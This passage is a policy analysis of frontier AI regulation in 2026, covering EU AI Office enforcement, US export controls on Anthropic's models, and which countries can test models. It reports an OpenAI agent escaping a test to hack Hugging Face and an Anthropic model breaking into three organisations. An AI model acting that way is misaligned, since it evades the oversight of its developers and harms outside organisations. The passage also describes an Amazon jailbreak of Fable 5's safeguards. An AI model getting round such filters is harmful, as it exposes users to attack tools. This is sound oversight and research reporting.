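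Signing is voluntary. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the same legal obligations another way.

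### One office for 27 states

Under the 5G toolbox, each government judges suppliers itself, but the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. Hungary can't declare a model harmless once the Commission has put it in the class, and Sweden can't add one that the Commission has left out. National authorities can only ask the Commission to act.

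Much of the difference comes from the legal basis. 5G security counted as a national matter, but lawmakers wrote the AI Act largely as a law for the EU's single market, in which a product should meet the same rules everywhere. This avoids 27 different decisions on the same model, but it also means nobody else can step in if the AI Office is slow or mistaken.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, and order a developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) reports that on 20 July the Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluating models, including how its testers get access to them.

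*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases". A recall would work for a model that customers use through its developer's servers, but not for downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the threshold or the procedure for designation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* confirmed the Commission's exclusive power over models and gave the AI Office more authority over products that developers build on their own models. The amendments postponed most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. While the amendments were still a proposal, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that this delay would not affect the office's powers over models.

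### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, puts the number of recipients at more than 30 but dates the requests about a week later.

Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

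It is unclear whether the law covers these incidents, a question Euronews raised in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) describes how the Commission might get around this exclusion by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

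If the lawyers who read the exemption broadly are right, a developer must tell the Commission about a large model while it is still in training, but may not have to explain what the model does at that stage. That would be a serious gap, because testers often switch off safeguards and the strongest models may stay inside a company for months before going on sale.

On 6 December Stanciuc cited a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. In four months it had used its power to ask questions but had not announced a fine or ordered a model off the market in these cases.

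Staffing may limit how much further the AI Office can go. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. The amended Act promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

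### A higher line in American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a training compute threshold, but sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will apply the same revenue threshold from January 2027 and require reports within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, which from 2028 will also require large developers to pay for annual independent audits.

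The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 falls between the European and Californian compute thresholds. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU would presume that such a model poses a systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model.

The revenue test protects universities and small companies from paperwork they can't afford, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing to sell would be exempt from most of the duties, whatever its model could do. Neither test would cover a low-revenue company that distilled a stronger model. The federal government has since tried a classified threshold based on cyber capability.

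### Objections from industry and safety researchers

When Meta refused to sign the code, it said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the EU to pause important parts of the Act for two years, saying the rules were unclear and would hold them back against foreign competitors. The complaint about uncertainty is partly fair. A company can calculate its training compute, but it can't be sure the AI Office will find its tiers "appropriate". However, more precise rules could prove too rigid, as Anthropic's own lists of controls did.

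The competitiveness argument seems weaker for this class than for the rest of the Act. Few European companies train models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and most of the companies that signed the July letter buy AI from others. They may even benefit if developers have to tell them more about the models they buy. But as chips get cheaper, smaller developers will also bear the cost of complying unless the Commission raises the threshold.

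Safety researchers worry that the system leaves too much to the companies. A developer chooses its own tiers, does most of the testing and can release the model without waiting for the AI Office's approval. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, who called current safeguards against AI threats "entirely inadequate" after the summer's incidents. Hobbs was talking about safeguards in general, but the incidents happened at companies that had signed the code.

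The Commission can reply that voluntary frameworks had no outside authority behind them, and that it can now demand the evidence and order changes. This is an improvement if the AI Office has enough staff to examine the evidence in time. If it takes four months to review a report, the developer will often have already replaced the model.

Even a well-staffed office could only regulate models that reach the EU market. Most leading developers will probably accept the rules to keep their European customers. But a developer that never offers its model in the EU has no duties under the Act, even if criminals use the model against European targets.

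## The American controls on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026

The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, but the American government can restrict access in more countries because most leading developers are American companies that serve foreign customers from computers in the United States. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against two new Anthropic models, and for two weeks no customer in any country could use either.

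### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's order, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives in full, covers only one dangerous capability, hacking. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of benchmark tests and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, makes that decision after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.

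The order imposes no duties on a developer whose model gets this label. A developer can voluntarily ask the government to assess a model in development. The developer can then give the government up to 30 days' access before anyone else, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model next. These organisations get early access to find and repair weak points in important systems. A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026), while some in the industry wanted 14.

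The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing them. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that a voluntary scheme can become an expectation once most competitors take part. The government demanded a licence only ten days later, under a different law.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders.

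Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It now had to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in California, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everybody.

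On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption covered the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to his letter as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.

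| From | Who could use Claude Fable 5 | Who could use Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Customers worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 American organisations on the government's list |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | Approved American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated access for others |

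OpenAI faced similar but milder controls. Two White House offices asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and launched the model with around 20 partners on 26 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer.

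In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but said they kept "the best tools" from defenders and foreign partners, among others. It also said the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't put together a complete one by itself.

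### Tiers of customers

Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model, they should score about the same on a test of hacking ability with all safeguards removed. Anthropic put them in different tiers because they have different safeguards and different intended users.

Fable 5 was the tier for general users. Its classifiers filtered out anything that looked like dangerous hacking, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too. Mythos 5 was the tier for vetted defenders, who regularly need to search software for vulnerabilities and would find Fable 5's restrictions frustrating.

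Customers now had to be on the government's list as well as trusted by Anthropic. This arrangement apparently outlasted the export controls. In July The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cited a CNBC report that both companies would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners. The White House disputed this, saying that companies take part voluntarily and that it doesn't approve releases. That may be legally correct, but a company that has just lost its newest product for nearly three weeks probably won't feel free to refuse.

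American chip controls sort buyers mainly by country. The letter of 12 June did not distinguish between countries, so a hospital in London needed the same licence as one in Moscow. From 26 June, access to Mythos 5 depended on the user's employer. An Indian engineer at a listed bank in Dallas could use the model, but a British engineer at a British hospital could not.

The known reasons for these moves had little to do with capability scores. Fable 5 was restricted because of a report about its safeguards, and the restriction was lifted after Anthropic added a new classifier and promised to cooperate more closely with the government. Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 after considering "diversion risks", the danger that it would reach the wrong people, and deciding that the approved partners had suitable safeguards. Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns.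 In OpenAI's case, the request came before the launch, so it couldn't have been based on anything customers had done with the model.

### What the reported bypass showed

The report came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials.

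Accounts of how serious the bypass was differ widely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), drawing on press reports, describes a fear that the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. According to Axios, the administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to the warning.

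Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the comparison is the right one, and anybody with the Amazon report could repeat it. If the result is accurate, the order did not hinder an attacker who wanted to use this technique, because they could have immediately used an older model instead.

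The comparison with Haiku 4.5 does less to address another worry, which the government may have had but did not state in its letter. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, so someone who has found a way past them for a routine task might find another for a dangerous one. In that case, Haiku 4.5 would no longer be the right comparison.

Anthropic replies that the filters have a wide margin. They block dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and many that are almost certainly harmless, and Anthropic believes the Amazon technique only got past the blocks on harmless ones. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a range of harmful abilities, though Anthropic thinks someone will eventually find one for any model. Thousands of hours of failed attempts are good evidence that finding one is difficult, but they can't show that it is impossible. Developers have the same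 problem when they try to rule out a dangerous capability.

The new classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more ordinary programming work. Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian testing group within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has reported their view correctly, the department had just acted against safeguards that its own experts thought highly of.

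Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how much ability it gives the attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

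By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. It might score quite high on effort and discovery, since asking a model to fix some code is a simple and obvious request. Anthropic's proposal of 30 June did not say how to combine the scores, and the overall result in this case would have depended on that.

### Whether using a model abroad is an export

Commerce often sends companies private letters telling them they need a licence for a particular sale. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. But no earlier letter had been nearly as broad as one covering every foreigner in the world.

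When a nurse in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, a server receives it and sends back an answer, but the model's weights don't move. American export rules cover sending an item abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. The letter makes sense only if answering the nurse counts as an export or a deemed export.

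Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that such access is an export. In 2016 the export office said that potential access to a technology alone is not a release of it. Ordinary software is a close comparison. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled person can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export.

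Commerce's best reply is probably that a foreign company can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The comparison with object code may be too favorable to Anthropic, because distillation is a cheap way to copy much of a model's ability. But distillation takes an enormous number of questions, so a rule aimed at it could limit heavy users without cutting off the nurse.

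Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested in Lawfare another way the rules might apply. They define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer might itself be controlled if it helps someone build attack software. This reading could cover a working exploit but hardly a summary of a patient's notes, yet the letter restricted the models as a whole.

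The legal grounds in the letter also fit the restrictions poorly. One was a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, and Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using it to restrict all users in all countries. The firm adds that the export office's website still carried the office's earlier opinions that remote use was not an export. Congress seemed to agree that the office lacked the power to control remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would create that power, according to CM Trade Law (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July.

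A court might have settled whether a model's answer is an export. On 23 June Legion, a start-up with employees in Canada that makes software for lawsuits and had been using Fable 5, sued the government (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). The controls ended a week later, which removed much of the basis for the suit. The chip rule of November 2026 restricts some remote computing by requiring a licence for the chips, so it doesn't establish that a model's answer is an export.

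### A testing framework nobody could read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this two days later without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) adds in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

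GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* summarises a report that officials told companies they planned to review only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. If so, a developer could avoid review by making a model's weights public. One possible reason for excluding open models is that early access gives the government little control over a model that anyone will soon be able to download. But knowing what such a model can do would still help hospitals and banks prepare.

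In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework under freedom of information law and then sued (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The framework was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

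The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) criticises the concentration of power more than the secrecy. The NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to judge which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. There are also no published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The paper proposes using government-funded research centres that hold security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and a civilian standards agency would publish the qualifications for trusted partners.

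This would take more time and money, and the assessors would still depend on the government for much of their income. But a second group of experts could look for errors in the tests while keeping them secret. CAISI might have been a natural choice for a public role, but Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports doubts about whether it can still share its findings publicly.

### Britain waits its turn

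Britain's AISI and the American government both tested Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch. AISI lost this pre-launch access in September. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it described as available only to "a set of U.S. organizations".

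A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The June tests are consistent with this policy if American agencies went first in those too.

Testing in sequence has some merit, because a model that can break into networks is dangerous to share, and each additional tester adds to the risk that it leaks or escapes. But AISI had years of experience and was testing the models for the same weaknesses, and two teams working at once would find more than one team alone. Making the British wait also means they would find any problems later, perhaps after American companies have started using the model.

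The administration soon reversed the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. Reuters, whose account the Straits Times carried as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), got no immediate comment from the White House or the two companies. In December AISI published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which suggests that Anthropic, at least, was sharing models early again.

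AISI's access has always been voluntary, so Britain could not formally object in September, and in October it still had no guarantee that the request wouldn't be made again for the next model.

### What it cost everyone else

Companies and hospitals abroad lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Axios reports that this stunted the cyber capabilities of America's allies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the G7 summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty".

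Slower access to Mythos models may matter more. Foreign partners were still waiting for access when the export controls ended on 30 June, and in September the next version again went to American organisations first. Fable 5 is a poor substitute because its classifiers block ambiguous requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities, and send them to the older Opus 4.8 instead.

Suppose an American hospital gets such a model in June and a Portuguese one gets it in September. If open-weight models catch up in 6 to 10 months, the lag AISI found in 2025, attackers could download a comparable model between December and the following April. The American hospital would have 6 to 10 months to find and repair its weak points before then, and the Portuguese hospital would have 3 to 7. If the lag were shorter, a three-month delay would take up a larger share of that time.

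The delay has some security benefit, because every new partner is another organisation from which someone might steal a password and use the model for an attack. The Commerce Department can also check a bank in Ohio more easily than one in Nairobi. The delay is much harder to justify for close allies, whose hospitals and power companies often run the same software as American ones. When a British engineer finds a flaw in a widely used program, the repair protects American users too.

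Some Americans objected for commercial reasons. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, warned that restricting access would undercut the strategy of winning the global AI race. Foreign governments also have to consider that, as Ropes & Gray points out, a developer outside the United States would have to give its unreleased model to a foreign intelligence agency to take part.

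### Acting fast or publishing the rules

The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for what Commerce did. If officials believe that a bypass gives foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious response is to stop access at once and debate the technical merits later, because an attack takes hours and the usual rulemaking process takes months. A suspension can also end, as this one did. If the bypass had been as bad as some officials evidently feared, losing Fable 5 for three weeks would have been a minor harm by comparison.

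There are also arguments for secrecy. Publishing the test questions would help developers train their models to pass or fail, whichever they preferred, and publishing a precise account of a bypass would help criminals.

These arguments support keeping a few things secret for a short time, but they don't explain why a developer should have to guess which finding will get its model recalled. In a letter on Rep. Liccardo's website (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. He could have answered all three questions without revealing how the bypass worked.

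Without such answers, people will suspect other motives. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and in late August a federal judge ruled that it had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI (Fortune, 2026). The government was expected to fight that ruling, which concerned a different department and decision, so it doesn't show that the June order was a punishment. A published standard, applied equally to OpenAI and Google, would have made it much easier to show that the order wasn't one.

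Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent and based on technical facts. Mayer Brown suggests a more modest improvement within existing law. Once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a temporary entry on the export control list, so that every developer would know which features trigger the controls.

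An emergency power could work with either idea if it expired quickly. For example, the government could suspend a model for ten days on its own judgement, and for longer only if independent testers with security clearance confirmed that the bypass gave an attacker something other models did not. In June, the testers would have run the Amazon tasks on a handful of older models. Anthropic reported on the first evening that other models could find the same flaws, so ten days should have been enough to check, and Fable 5 would probably have been back about a week earlier.

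Foreign governments would need more than that before they could adopt an American tier. A ministry in Brasília can't see the NSA's tests, doesn't know the threshold, and may learn that a model has crossed it only when the ministry loses access. Letting cleared assessors from a few allied countries repeat the tests would help those countries, but the others would still rely on a decision that the United States made for its own security and that Lutnick's letters left it free to change.

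## Which countries can test frontier models and act on the results

Few governments could check a risk tier assigned by the United States, even if the US government shared the tests. They would need staff who could repeat the tests, and laws and agencies to act on the results. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published a survey of how well 24 countries meet these needs.

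### How 24 countries scored

Qiao and colleagues chose 13 high-income countries, including the United States, Britain and Saudi Arabia, and eight upper-middle-income ones, including China, Brazil and South Africa. Egypt, Ethiopia and India make up the poorest group. They sorted 130 yes-or-no questions into 22 indicators and six dimensions, and used public documents to answer them for each country. Laws and institutions counted if they existed by 31 August 2026, and actions such as fines and emergency exercises counted if they had happened since January 2024.

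Each country gets a grade for every indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. The grade depends on which of the indicator's yes-or-no questions are answered yes, not on how many. On the testing indicator, for example, a country gets a B if a university there has published the results of red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It gets an A if someone in the country has also published a test of an agent or a complete system, and an S if it also has a procedure for assessing models before deployment.

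The researchers describe S and A grades as "relatively stable arrangements". The table gives the share of countries with either grade for two indicators from each dimension.

| Dimension | Stronger area | Weaker area |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | Setting standards: about two-thirds | Laws and ethical rules: more than half |
| Technical safety and evaluation | Safety research: nearly half | Control over deployment: about a fifth |
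| Verification and compliance | Independent verification: more than 40% | Incident reporting: about a quarter |
| Monitoring and response | Spotting risks: about two-thirds | Responding to incidents: about 40% |
| Accountability | Tracing what agents do: about a third | Dividing responsibility in law: about a quarter |
| International cooperation | Joining international bodies: more than half | Cross-border warnings and exercises: under 30% |

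High-income countries did much better overall than the other two groups, which were about level with each other. Upper-middle-income countries were weak in accountability and international cooperation, while the poorest group was weak in testing and accountability. But that group has only three members, so India accounts for a third of its results.

The grades show whether an arrangement exists, not how good it is. Companies' own test reports count towards the testing indicator, so a country could get an A without any government testers. The tested model doesn't have to be a frontier one either. The indicator for control over deployment is stricter, because an A requires that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A government that has strong powers but has had no occasion to use them gets a B at best, so more than a fifth of the countries could probably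 restrict a model if they had to.

The grades for France, Germany and Italy reflect EU law, although the AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules for frontier models. A country that doesn't publish its arrangements may get a lower grade than it deserves.

The report grades China alongside China's rivals, so it also matters who wrote it. Two of its three leaders work in Beijing and one in Cambridge, and the whole writing group works at Chinese institutions. Contributors include Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and foreign groups such as the British Standards Institution. The appendix prints the criteria for every grade, so a critic could regrade any country. The researchers give no total scores and warn readers not to treat the results as a ranking or apply them to countries outside the sample, such as Kenya, which has a government testing institute.

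### What it takes to act on a result

If Brazil heard that a new closed model could break into hospital networks, it would need access to the model before it could decide for itself whether to restrict it. The American government has considerable influence over its own developers, and the EU can legally demand access to models on its market, but most other governments have to ask. The Straits Times reported that even Britain regained its early access this autumn only after Washington dropped an objection. Countries with neither a leading developer nor a large market have the least bargaining power.

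Such countries usually have to wait until a model is on sale to test it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 evaluation projects in or about Africa. None documented access to a model before its release, or to the inner workings of a closed one. The projects' findings could only come after the developer had decided to release the model.

Brazil would then need skilled testers and secure computing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which argues for compulsory government testing before the most advanced models are released, recommends that governments invest in both. The hardware can be fairly cheap if the model is open. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 405 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and a server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. At $3 an hour per chip, renting that server for a week would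 cost about $4,000.

Skilled people are often harder to find than computing power. Adan and colleagues cite a UN figure that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing power, but they also describe a study for which one consumer graphics card was enough. In that study, researchers in Barcelona tested an AI system on fetal scans from five African countries. African hospitals supplied the scans but did not help design the study or analyse the results.

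Fewer than 40% of the countries in the World Internet Conference survey, or nine at most, have stable arrangements for red teaming and similar tests. At least four of the 13 rich countries surveyed therefore lack them.

A country can act on a test result only if some authority has the legal power to do so. Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025 over privacy, without testing whether the model was dangerous. Britain's AISI does test some of the world's strongest models, but only by agreement with their developers. More than half of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for laws and ethical rules, but a country can earn an A for these with a rule on labelling AI-made images and an investigation into one chatbot. Neither would help Brazil restrict a hacking model, and a middle-income country with a national AI strategy but no binding law would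 have even less legal basis for doing so.

Governments also need to hear about attacks, because a model may turn out to be more dangerous than it appeared in testing. If criminals used a model to attack a hospital in Recife, the hospital would have to report the attack, and an agency would have to identify the model and warn its developer and other governments. Only about six of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, so at least seven of the rich countries do not.

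The last requirement is control over deployment, which depends on where the model runs. The developer's home country can order the company to withdraw the model. A country that hosts the data centre can make the operator refuse a customer. A country whose people use the model through foreign servers can only block the website and forbid its public bodies from buying access.

### Three joint tests

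Some governments already test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China, India and Brazil are not members. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name and Britain became its coordinator around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

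The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have published three joint tests, all meant to compare testing methods rather than to decide whether a model was dangerous. In the first, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores each institute recorded for the model on school mathematics problems and on a reading test that included unanswerable questions.

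| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after correction | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |

In mathematics, all three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes had used the same examples. The institutes shared their code and records and found two causes of the gap. Their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and they set different limits on how much the model could write. A correct answer counts as wrong if the program can't find it or the model runs out of space before giving it.

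The reading scores differed for another reason. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model simple instructions, while the American team told it to reason first and refined its instructions for this test. There was no mistake to correct. A threshold of 80 would have fallen between the American result and the other two. The British and American margins of error, 0.4 and 0.3 points, did not reflect the gap of more than nine points between their scores.

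The institutes agreed on much more beforehand in the second exercise, which they presented in Paris in February 2025. They settled the instructions and software for the cyber tests in advance, which saved time. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, with 6,000 newly translated prompts. Native speakers found that the automated graders made errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

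Singapore ran the main tests in all ten languages, which made the results easier to compare. Only Australia and Japan repeated any of the tests, so most institutes had no runs of their own to check Singapore's against.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore ran tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information, while institutes from Britain, the EU and Australia gave two open models 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. A higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choices more random, hurt one model but not the other. The report's closing summary swaps the two models by mistake, so a tester who read only the summary would adjust the wrong one.

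Some tasks were faulty. The instructions for one named the file encrypt.txt when the real file was encrypt.py, and four of the ten attempts failed because of it. 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's showed signs of problems with the test environment. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the scores may have been too low.

Canada's institute found that one model leaked private information less often in Farsi than in English, apparently because it was worse at carrying out harmful instructions in Farsi. The institute expects such models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

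These exercises show that institutes can find the reasons for a disagreement if they share their records, but not that ten governments would agree on the tier of a frontier model that can attack real networks. Adan and colleagues found no joint test published since July 2025, though the members completed their first best-practice guidance in 2026. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a smaller project with South Korea on whether agents leak data.

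The work was also unevenly divided. The institutes that led each exercise ran the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks in 2025, including some on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether either country wanted a larger role.

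### Taking part without a testing institute

The cheapest option for a country without testers is to accept another country's results. Chemical regulators have done this since 1981. An agreement of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires a government to accept a safety study from another member if the laboratory followed agreed rules and passed inspections. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. India, Brazil and South Africa have joined the agreement without being OECD members. Kenya could likewise accept British test data on an AI model without having to accept Britain's risk tier for it.

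Trust is harder to establish in AI because the leading testers often come from the same country as the developer. The American institute, CAISI (2026), wrote that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Any national institute might do the same, but Brazil would have reason to hesitate before relying on a low risk score from CAISI for an American model, or from a Chinese institute for a Chinese one. Access to the test records would help Brazil judge the score, since such records explained Singapore's low mathematics score. In the network's Seoul publications, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except about material such as biological or hacking test sets. A small team with access to the model could also rerun part of the test to check for weak elicitation.

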